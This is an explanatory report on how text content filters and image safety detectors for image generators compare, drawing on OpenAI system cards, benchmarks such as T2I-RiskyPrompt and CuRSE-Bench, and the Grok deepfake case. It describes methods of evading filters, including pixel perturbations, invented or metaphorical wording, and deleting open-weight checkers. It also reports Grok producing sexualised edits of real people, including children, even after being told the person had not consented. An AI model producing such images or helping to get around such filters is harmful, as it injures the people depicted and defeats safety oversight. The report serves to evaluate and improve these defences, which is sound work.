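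They also proved a limited guarantee that holds against any attacker. If a picture's score exceeds the threshold by d, its verdict cannot change as long as the embedding moves by no more than this fraction of its length:

largest safe shift = 2d / (100 + 2d)

For a picture with a score of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, d is 0.45 and the safe shift is 0.9%, though Das and colleagues say the true limit is probably higher. This guarantee applies to shifts in the embedding. Croce and colleagues found that a barely visible change to the pixels can move an ordinary CLIP embedding far enough to flip most verdicts, so the guarantee offers little assurance for uploaded pictures unless the encoder itself is stable.

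## How do image detectors compare with text content filters?

A text content filter reads only the prompt, so changing the pixels of an uploaded picture has no effect on it. Text filters fail for other reasons, such as unusual wording or a request that leaves out the harmful part. Many products therefore run both a text filter and an image detector. The second check helps less if both miss the same images.

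### How a text filter decides

The simplest text filter is a blocklist, which refuses any prompt containing a listed word or phrase. It is fast and easy to inspect, but it ignores context. A blocklist containing "nude" would refuse "nude lipstick" and accept "wearing nothing at all".

A text classifier scores the whole prompt. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how text filters handle dialects, describes three common filters. NSFW-T builds on DistilBERT, a small language model, and flags a prompt when its score reaches 0.5. OpenAI's Moderation API returns a separate score for each category of harm. Latent Guard converts the prompt's embedding into a second one, using a conversion trained to bring out harmful content. It then compares this second embedding with stored embeddings of harmful concepts and flags the prompt if it is close enough to any of them. The Stable Diffusion safety checker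 makes a similar comparison with images.

An embedding check can also use the numbers that the generator itself receives. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, found that the marker's embedding summarises the prompt. They trained a small neural network to classify prompts from this embedding. This helps against hostile prompts that contain meaningless-looking symbols chosen to produce a harmful embedding. Such prompts look harmless to a reader, but their embeddings were the easiest to separate from those of ordinary prompts. Across the attacks tested, the success rate was at most 5.48% against SafeGuider and ranged from 2.06% to 99.16% against commercial moderation services.

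Language models can read a prompt alongside a written policy, much as a VLM does with a picture. They can also help expose disguised requests. For example, Qi and colleagues describe GuardT2I, a filter that uses a language model to turn the generator's text embedding back into ordinary words before checking them.

Text filters run before the generator starts, so the system can still change the request. SafeGuider searches for a version of an unsafe prompt's embedding that keeps the harmless content, so that the user gets a safe picture instead of a refusal.

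### What the prompt leaves out

A text filter checks only what the user wrote, but the generator always adds details that aren't in the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the I2P prompts scored as toxic, although Q16 and NudeNet flagged 39% of the resulting images. A prompt's toxicity correlated only weakly with how often its images were inappropriate. Blocking every toxic prompt would have lowered the flag rate only to about 38%, even if all the images from those prompts had been flagged. The researchers concluded that suppressing "bad" words is not a reliable safeguard.

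The 1.5% figure understates how unsafe the prompts are. It comes from the Perspective API, a Google tool for finding abusive comments, and a prompt can describe a naked body or a corpse without being abusive. A filter designed for image prompts would probably flag more of them. The figure is therefore strong evidence against using a filter built for online comments on image prompts, but weaker evidence against text filters in general.

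Two harmless things can also have an unsafe meaning when they appear together. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collects 51 such pairs. For example, a syringe with white powder suggests drug use, and a child in an arcade suggests underage gambling. The researchers sent 510 prompts based on these pairs to OpenAI's GPT-image-2. According to their own image classifier, 84% of the requests produced a picture that contained both things and had the unsafe meaning.

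There is no reason to put "syringe" or "powder" on a blocklist. But a language model wrote the prompts and was told to bring out the risk through how the two things interact, so the risk may be clear from the full sentence even when it isn't from the separate words. The test is therefore harder for blocklists than for filters that interpret the whole prompt. Some of the unsafe meanings are also debatable, since syringes and white powder appear together in pharmacies too.

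Edits are harder for a text filter because part of the request is in the uploaded picture. A user might upload a photograph of white powder and type "add a syringe". Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that GPT-image-2 produced an unsafe combination in 30% of such edits, and in 67% of cases when asked to merge two harmless pictures. The rate for edits was lower largely because many edits failed. Only 41% of the edited pictures contained both things, compared with 88% of those made from text alone.

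### What the picture leaves out

The prompt often includes information about the user's purpose that the image lacks, which helped Llama Guard 4 in Zhu and colleagues' test. But users can lie about their purpose, for example by asking for a film prop when they want a forged bank statement.

A moderation model that accepts both text and images may check images for fewer kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories for its Moderation API. Six cover both text and images: three kinds of self-harm content, two of violence, and sexual content. The other seven, which include hate, harassment, advice on illegal acts, and sexual content involving minors, cover only text. A developer who submits only generated images therefore gets no protection from the API in those seven categories.

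Text is also easier to judge in some categories than in others. When OpenAI released the model in September 2024, it measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On text alone, the model scored 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

### OpenAI's test of both layers

OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports each layer's results on the same images, so the layers can be compared directly. The prompt layer uses classifiers to check the request before generation. The image layer is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies.

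OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generated one image from each. A separate grading model judged that 685 of these images (22.0%) violated the policy. OpenAI then checked which of the 685 each layer would have caught by itself. It repeated the test in thinking mode, where the system can reason and search the web before making the image. Violations were rarer in this mode, so OpenAI ran the prompts more than once, and 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) violated the policy.

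The four middle rows of this table follow from OpenAI's published counts.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by neither | 27 | 58 |
| Recall, image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall, prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
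| Recall, both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The image layer caught more than the prompt layer in both modes, but adding the prompt layer still reduced the number of violating images that got through from 87 to 27 in standard mode and from 107 to 58 in thinking mode.

Both layers had lower recall in thinking mode, and the prompt layer's fell much further. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn hostile requests into safe pictures, so the remaining violations may come from requests whose harm is harder to recognise. Another is that the model plans more of the picture itself, so the user's prompt may describe less of its content. These explanations can't be distinguished using the published figures. The lower recall did not make the product less safe in this test, because the model produced fewer violations. Uncaught violations made up 0.9% of all images in standard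 mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

The comparison covers only recall, as OpenAI does not report how many harmless requests or pictures each layer would have blocked. The image layer's higher recall could therefore reflect a stricter setting as well as a better ability to tell harmful content from harmless. OpenAI's later card for Images 2.5 does not resolve this because it gives only the combined result.

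### Do the layers fail together?

Two filters protect best when they miss different images. If their errors were independent, the share of images that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

expected joint misses = violating images × image layer's miss rate × prompt layer's miss rate

standard mode: 685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

thinking mode: 464 × (107/464) × (242/464) ≈ 56

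The actual numbers were 27 and 58. If the prompt layer had missed everything the image layer missed, they would have been 87 and 107. Both results are therefore much closer to independence than to complete overlap.

In standard mode, the prompt layer and the image layer had a slight tendency to miss the same images. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so the evidence for a link is weak. In thinking mode the figures were 48% and 46%, which gives no sign of a link. But many of the 464 thinking-mode images came from repeated runs of the same prompts, so they provide less information than 464 separate cases would.

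The totals could also hide differences between kinds of content. For example, the layers might fail together on political images and complement each other on violent ones. OpenAI did not publish each layer's results by category.

A larger uncertainty comes from the grading model, which decided what counted as a violation. OpenAI ran it with high reasoning effort and used the consensus of ten judgements. Repeating a judgement reduces random mistakes, but it does not help if the model consistently fails to recognise some kind of harm. If the image layer misses that harm too, those images are not counted as violations, and nobody can detect the error from the results.

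A few violating images that neither the grader nor the image layer detected would lower the true recall considerably. Suppose there were 50 more of these in standard mode, and the prompt layer caught 5 of them. The image layer's true recall would be 81% instead of 87%, and the combined recall would be 90% instead of 96%. Both layers would have missed the same 72 images, about twice the 37 expected if their misses were independent. The near-independence in OpenAI's figures therefore applies only to harms that the grader could detect.

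Some harms get past both kinds of filter. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts for everyday-looking scenes that carry a harmful meaning in one part of the world, such as an insulting gesture or a coded political symbol. For each prompt, at least one native speaker from the region confirmed that it was harmful there. The researchers ran some of the prompts through five image-generation systems with their usual safeguards. On average, 96.3% of these prompts got past both the text filter and the image filter.

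That figure is high partly because Jang and colleagues discarded any draft that revealed the harmful meaning. But it shows why a second filter may add little in such cases. The words name an ordinary object, the picture shows that object, and neither filter has the background knowledge to recognize the harmful meaning.

Giving a language model cultural background helps it somewhat in recognizing harm. The researchers had a model read a description of each scene and rate its harm from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.92 without cultural background and 7.74 with notes on the relevant region. The notes made almost no difference for prompts whose harm is obvious anywhere. On the East Asian prompts, notes on the wrong region lowered the ratings. The average was 7.67 with notes on East Asia, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with notes on Europe. These differences probably understate the problem of missing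 cultural knowledge, because the instructions always named the kind of harm to look for, and a moderator doesn't have that hint.

### A benchmark on which text filters win

Text filters did far better than image detectors in T2I-RiskyPrompt, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues on which Q16 missed most pornography. The researchers added four filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4, first one at a time and then together. Two filters check the prompt (a keyword list and the classifier NSFW-T), and two check the image (LAION's detector and Q16). They generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one risky image got through. The table gives the percentage of successful prompts, so a lower number means a better filter.

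| Content | No filter | Keywords | NSFW-T | LAION's detector | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 17.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Bloody content | 67.6 | 11.6 | 26.1 | 67.0 | 18.0 | 11.2 |
| Terrifying content | 85.2 | 22.1 | 27.6 | 83.7 | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| Company logos | 73.7 | 2.3 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 2.3 |
| Political figures | 91.4 | 17.8 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 75.7 | 17.7 |
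| Average of 14 categories | 79.0 | 11.9 | 24.7 | 66.2 | 51.0 | 8.9 |

(The paper prints 17.0 as NSFW-T's average, but its figures for the 14 categories average 24.7.)

Zhang and colleagues infer that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in images. OpenAI's results suggest the opposite, but much of the disagreement comes from the design of the benchmark.

The prompts are unusually explicit about the risk. The researchers had a language model rewrite each one to emphasise its risk category, then dropped the prompts whose images did not show the intended content. The remaining prompts therefore nearly always match their images, which removes the mismatched cases where a text filter is weakest. The rewriting also made the prompts much more fluent. Their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, is 86, compared with 2,587 for I2P, whose prompts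 came from real users.

The keyword list had a further advantage, because the researchers built it from the benchmark's own prompts. For most categories, they took the 20 most frequent risky words. For logos, cartoon characters and political figures, they listed every name that appeared. In some categories, such as blood and drug crimes, a single keyword identified about 90% of the prompts. A list written in advance for real users would miss names and words that nobody had thought to include. The test also contained no harmless prompts, so it does not show how often the list would block harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a company's headquarters.

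The two image detectors are old, and each covers only some of the 14 categories. Q16 does cover bloody and terrifying content, and it let slightly less of that through than NSFW-T did.

Newer models that judge images narrow the gap with text filters. On the benchmark's confirmed risky images, Q16 caught 47.9% on average and LAION's detector 17.1%. Six general-purpose vision-language models (VLMs) caught between 59.3% and 76.1% when given only a definition of each category. The keyword list caught 92.9% when applied to the image-generation prompts. The best VLM reached 91.8% once it also received the benchmark's descriptions of the risky details to look for. Judging the image therefore worked about as well as judging the text when both methods had comparable help from the benchmark.

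The keyword list's lead also depends on users writing openly. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to disguise the prompts. One replaced risky words with invented ones that the generator still interpreted as intended. This defeated the keyword list in many categories, but NSFW-T often caught these prompts because their embeddings still carried the risky meaning. Methods that used a language model to rephrase the request in metaphors or other indirect wording worked better against NSFW-T. Both disguised and undisguised prompts got past the image detectors more often than past the text filters.

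### Languages and false alarms

A text filter has to work in every language users write prompts in. OpenAI reports that an update to its moderation model improved accuracy across forty languages, but gives no figure for any of them. CuRSE-Bench uses only English prompts, and Jang and colleagues point out that a filter tuned to English would have less information to work with in Chinese, Hindi or Arabic. A detector that examines the finished picture does not depend on the prompt's language, but it still has to read any writing in the picture and may miss the meaning of a local symbol.

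The two kinds of filter also make different false alarms. Text filters can wrongly flag words that have more than one meaning or that often appear in harmful texts. For example, a classifier may learn to treat the name of an ethnic group as a sign of hate because many hateful training examples mention one. To counter this, OpenAI generated sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", filled the gap with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket, and labelled only the sentences about people as hateful. Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier model's average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Similarly, LAION's detector learned to associate women's faces with pornography.

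Some false alarms have no obvious cause. Qi and colleagues illustrate a drawback of external filters with a refused request for a picture of a woman walking along a pavement. After such a refusal, the user can at least reword the request. Rewording may not help when an image detector wrongly blocks a finished picture, because the user doesn't know what in the picture caused the block.

| | Text content filter | Image safety detector |
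|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before generation | On uploads before generation, on the picture during or after it |
| Cost | A refusal costs no generation | Blocking a finished picture wastes the generation |
| Unstated content | Misses what the generator adds | Can catch it if it is visible |
| Intent | Can use what the user says, which may be false | Has only what the picture shows, unless it also receives the prompt |
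| Languages | Must understand the language of the prompt | Independent of the prompt's language, but must read writing in the picture |
| Uploaded images | Cannot examine them | Can examine them, but may need the instruction to recognise a harmful edit |
| Typical false alarms | Ambiguous words, names of groups | Nude art, medical pictures, swimwear, ordinary photographs of women |

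## What do products that combine several filters still let through?

A company that runs its own generator can put a filter at every stage, and users cannot switch them off. OpenAI has published test results for this kind of setup since 2025. xAI says its chatbot Grok also had filters on prompts and pictures, but people still used it to make sexualised pictures of real people on a very large scale. Anyone who runs an open generator on their own computer can avoid all these filters.

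### OpenAI's filters since 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three checks on each request. First, the chat model could refuse to start the generator. If it didn't refuse, text and image classifiers checked the prompt and could block it. Finally, a classifier for child sexual abuse material and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" checked the finished picture. The monitor was an early version of the model later used as the image layer in Images 2.0, and it works more like LlavaGuard than like NudeNet.

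ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, has checks at the same points as Images 2.0, released in April, but relies more on language models. They now compare the request with the policy, where Images 2.0 used safety classifiers to screen it. The reasoning monitor, which OpenAI first described as an output check, now also reviews prompts and uploaded pictures. OpenAI also lists the joint check of uploads and prompts, which looks for malicious edits.

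The 2025 tests measured wrongful refusals as well as unsafe pictures. OpenAI used conversations written by outside testers who tried to get past the safeguards, synthetic conversations based on its policies, and text prompts meant to reflect real use. The table gives both error rates in percent, first for the filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals added.

| Test set | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with refusals |
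|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On the outside testers' conversations, the extra layer lowered the unsafe rate by 1.6 points and raised the wrongful refusal rate by 8.5 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the unsafe pictures it stopped were, which the totals do not show. For erotic content, the filters alone wrongly refused 8.8% of the testers' requests and 12.5% of the synthetic ones.

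The real-world set has the fewest wrongful refusals but the highest unsafe rate. OpenAI drew its examples from across the safety categories, so the set probably contains many more sensitive requests than ordinary traffic. Its 7% unsafe rate therefore doesn't mean that 7% of all ChatGPT pictures were unsafe.

### The Images 2.5 results by category

OpenAI tested the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For each prompt, the user would get a safe picture, no picture or an unsafe picture. The table gives percentages of prompts. The first two columns of figures are for Sunburst, and the last three compare the rate of unsafe pictures shown.

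| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe shown, Sunburst | Unsafe shown, Flare | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 2.07 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
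| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 3.27 | 2.45 |
| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 1.53 | 2.08 |
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.64 |

Sexual and hateful prompts produced unsafe pictures at similarly low rates, but for different reasons. The filters blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, so a fault in the filters could expose users to many unsafe pictures. Safety depended less on the filters for hateful prompts, 87.7% of which produced a safe picture without being blocked. The generator may have left out the hateful part, or the prompts may have been less effective at producing it.

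The highest rate is for wrongdoing, where Sunburst and Flare both did slightly worse than Images 2.0. OpenAI does not list the pictures, but this category may include some that are harmful because of how people can use them, such as the forged records that Zhu and colleagues found detectors handle poorly.

None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant, overall or in any category. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems using only the prompts on which their outcomes differ, and there were few of those. The three percentages for sexual content are consistent with one, two and four unsafe pictures from 193 prompts, so the apparent fourfold improvement from Images 2.0 to Sunburst is a difference of three pictures. The 2.56% for extremism is consistent with a single picture from 39 prompts. The overall rise in safe pictures with Sunburst, from 75.2%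 to 77.0%, is statistically significant.

These results are hard to compare with the ones OpenAI published in April, which give the filters' recall on pictures already graded as violations. The September figures instead count a prompt as blocked if the user would see no picture. A blocked prompt might have produced a harmless picture, so the share blocked cannot be used to calculate recall. It also does not show how much each filter contributed.

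The rates for Images 2.0 show how much the test method can affect the results. In April, 27 of 3,112 prompts (0.87%) led to an unsafe picture that neither layer caught in standard mode. The September rate was almost twice as high, at 1.64%. The September percentages fit a test of the same size, with 51 unsafe pictures for Images 2.0, 44 for Flare and 34 for Sunburst. The prompts, the grading or the definition of harm may have changed between the tests. Comparing April's 0.87% with Sunburst's 1.09% would wrongly suggest that the newer product was less safe.

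Neither 2026 card reports how often the filters block harmless requests or how common hostile prompts are in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, Sunburst would show about 11 unsafe pictures per million requests, not counting any that came from innocent prompts. If it also wrongly refused 0.4% of the other requests, the rate for OpenAI's filters on the company's real-world set in 2025, it would block about 4,000 harmless requests per million.

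The rate per attempt is more relevant for someone determined to get an unsafe picture. At 1.09% per attempt, 64 independent attempts would give even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since some prompts work better than others and a user can learn from failures. A company therefore also needs to notice patterns across requests, which a detector that examines one picture at a time cannot do.

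### Diagrams with dangerous instructions

Image generators can now produce long, legible text, so an infographic can contain the same harmful instructions as a written answer. A filter on the chatbot's text would miss them, and a detector trained on nudity and violence would be unlikely to flag a diagram.

Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to make it produce pictures that could help a novice create dangerous substances such as biotoxins. An expert on biological weapons reviewed the results and found a few accurate enough that they might help. In response, OpenAI wrote an image version of its biological safety policy. The reasoning monitor applies it to every upload and finished picture, and generation stops if any picture violates it.

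Besides recognising objects, a detector has to read the labels, work out how the steps fit together and know enough biology to tell a textbook diagram from usable instructions. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 pictures from this risk category and found its precision and recall comparable to those of the company's text filters, but did not publish the figures. Precision also depends on which harmless pictures the test includes, and biology lessons contain many diagrams that could cause false alarms.

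OpenAI tested Images 2.5 differently. It adapted questions from its language model evaluations and had the generator write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture. A grader marked only the answer. Neither model reached the level that OpenAI classes as high biological capability, but the company kept the safeguards. The result does not contradict the expert's finding about Images 2.0, because answering questions correctly and drawing a useful diagram are different abilities.

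Automated systems and human reviewers also look across past conversations for biological misuse, using the monitor's verdicts as one signal. OpenAI suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. This review can catch a user who spreads a request over several innocent-looking pictures, but only after the user has received them.

### Sexual images of children

Companies find known abuse images by matching digital fingerprints, called hashes, as LAION did to clean its dataset. OpenAI checks every upload this way with Safer, a product of the child-protection organisation Thorn. When a match is confirmed, OpenAI rejects the image, bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

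Catalogues of known images don't include newly generated pictures, so OpenAI also runs Thorn's classifier for unknown material on uploads and generated pictures, along with its own classifier for sexual content involving minors. In Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), one in eight teenagers surveyed knew someone who had been targeted with fake sexual images.

When the 4o generator launched, OpenAI also banned edits of realistic pictures of children, whether sexual or not. To enforce the ban, it built a classifier that sorts uploads into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child counts as a child. On a test set of nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier caught 97% of the 1,113 pictures of realistic children with a precision of 80%. It missed about 33 of them and wrongly labelled about 270 other pictures as children.

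Many of those 270 were probably young-looking adults. The classifier failed to recognise 22% of the realistic adults, or about 206 people, so at least 64 of the false alarms must have been drawings or other unrealistic pictures. OpenAI deliberately had the classifier treat doubtful cases as children. Being unable to edit a holiday photograph is a minor inconvenience for an adult compared with the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

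Developers usually test a whole system by asking testers to produce images it should block and counting how many get through. They cannot do this for sexual images of children, because making or possessing them is a crime in many countries and companies generally have no exemption for safety testing. Published benchmarks cannot contain such images either.

A developer can test parts of the system on lawful pictures, such as an age classifier on ordinary photographs and a nudity classifier on pictures of adults. But the parts may behave differently together. If the age classifier has a recall of 97% and the nudity classifier 95% (the second figure is invented), a rule that requires both to flag a picture would catch about 92% of the pictures it should, if their errors are independent. If the nudity classifier was trained only on adults, it might do worse on pictures of children. OpenAI runs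 additional evaluations for categories involving minors, but its Images 2.5 results have no separate row for them.

### Sexualised edits made with Grok

Grok is available through its own app and website and on the social network X. It has been able to edit pictures on X since spring 2025, and in July xAI introduced a model that better preserved a person's face. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Within days, users were producing sexualised pictures of real people, including children, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

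Estimates of the scale depend on what is counted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them showing children. A press estimate for roughly the same period was 1.8 million. Another non-profit, AI Forensics, examined over 20,000 of Grok's images from around the New Year and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the total, but noted that X and xAI did not deny that such images were present.

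xAI told the commissioner that it already had filters on inputs and outputs. Its examples were classifiers that looked for particular words, such as "child", and lists of hashes of known abuse images. Neither is well suited to this problem. Some users got around the safeguards with harmless-sounding words, and a new edit of someone's photograph matches no known hash. It is unclear what else the output filter looked for, or whether it failed to recognise these pictures or had no rule against them.

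AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports on lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November, in which the two American states blame the companies' rules. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" meant to produce nudity. It also cites Grok's published instructions, which included the direction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. The developer, now named SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such material has no place on its services and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

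A detector that looks only for exposed body parts would have missed many of the pictures, because the people in them still wore some clothing. An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so the practical rule is to refuse all edits that undress a real person. A system that has both the original photograph and the edit can enforce this rule by checking whether the edit removed clothing.

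The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also held the companies responsible, although they argued that users were responsible for what they made. The commissioner held that if checking everyone's consent was impractical, the companies had to prevent sexualised edits instead. In its privacy assessment, xAI had rated the occasional production of such images as a "low" risk and had not considered that many users might make them at once. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, adds that X's three annual risk reports to the European Union never assessed Grok. She also cites a report that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

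xAI began investigating on 28 December but took until 8 January to block the requests on Grok's public X account. On the same day it restricted image generation there to paying users. It extended the blocks to its other services on 14 January. By then, AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in close to 10% of the images it sampled, down from more than half. Simple restrictions evidently had a large effect, though the figures cannot separate the new blocks from the loss of non-paying users.

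After the restrictions, nine journalists tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok still produced sexualized images in some cases, even when they told it that the person did not consent. ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot declined similar requests, according to Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), Wired found in June that dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website.

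X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had roughly halved Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations". It did not give the original total, so outsiders could not work out how many remained. xAI had no reliable way to count harmful images on its own app and website. xAI later introduced better detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, but the commissioner found in June that it had not shown that these safeguards worked. The companies declined to suspend the image generator, but promised quarterly reports with statistics and annual independent audits.

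Other investigations are still open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in October the British regulator narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached a finding. The European Commission had not finished its investigation by early December.

### Generators whose users control the filters

OpenAI and xAI run their generators on their own computers, so they can add a filter quickly. The developer of an open-weight generator publishes the model's weights, so anyone with a suitable machine can run it. The generator may come with a detector, such as the Stable Diffusion safety checker, but the detector is a separate program that runs on the finished picture. A user can delete that step and the generator will still work. A more accurate detector would not help, because the user could delete it too.

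Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove. Developers can filter the training data or edit the model so that it no longer produces certain content. But a user can train the model further on the missing material, and filtering is incomplete. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced some nudity despite its filtered training data.

A social network can still run detectors on uploaded pictures, whatever software made them, and share hashes of pictures that victims have reported. This does nothing about pictures that people keep to themselves or post on sites that welcome them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites linked to sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with such material. Eight members had manipulated pictures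 currently online, and another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to an undressing app beside their portrait or biography.

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers need adequate technical safeguards, which can include abuse detection. It is unclear whether a detector that users can delete would be adequate. The wording Jarovsky quotes covers "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, so it may not apply to many of the Grok edits that left people in minimal clothing.

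A legal duty to screen also has little effect on operators who ignore it. The day after the EU's ban on AI "nudification" began, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Shultz and colleagues want the ban to also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They also propose duties for the app stores, payment providers and web hosts that these sites depend on, which those companies could meet without inspecting images.
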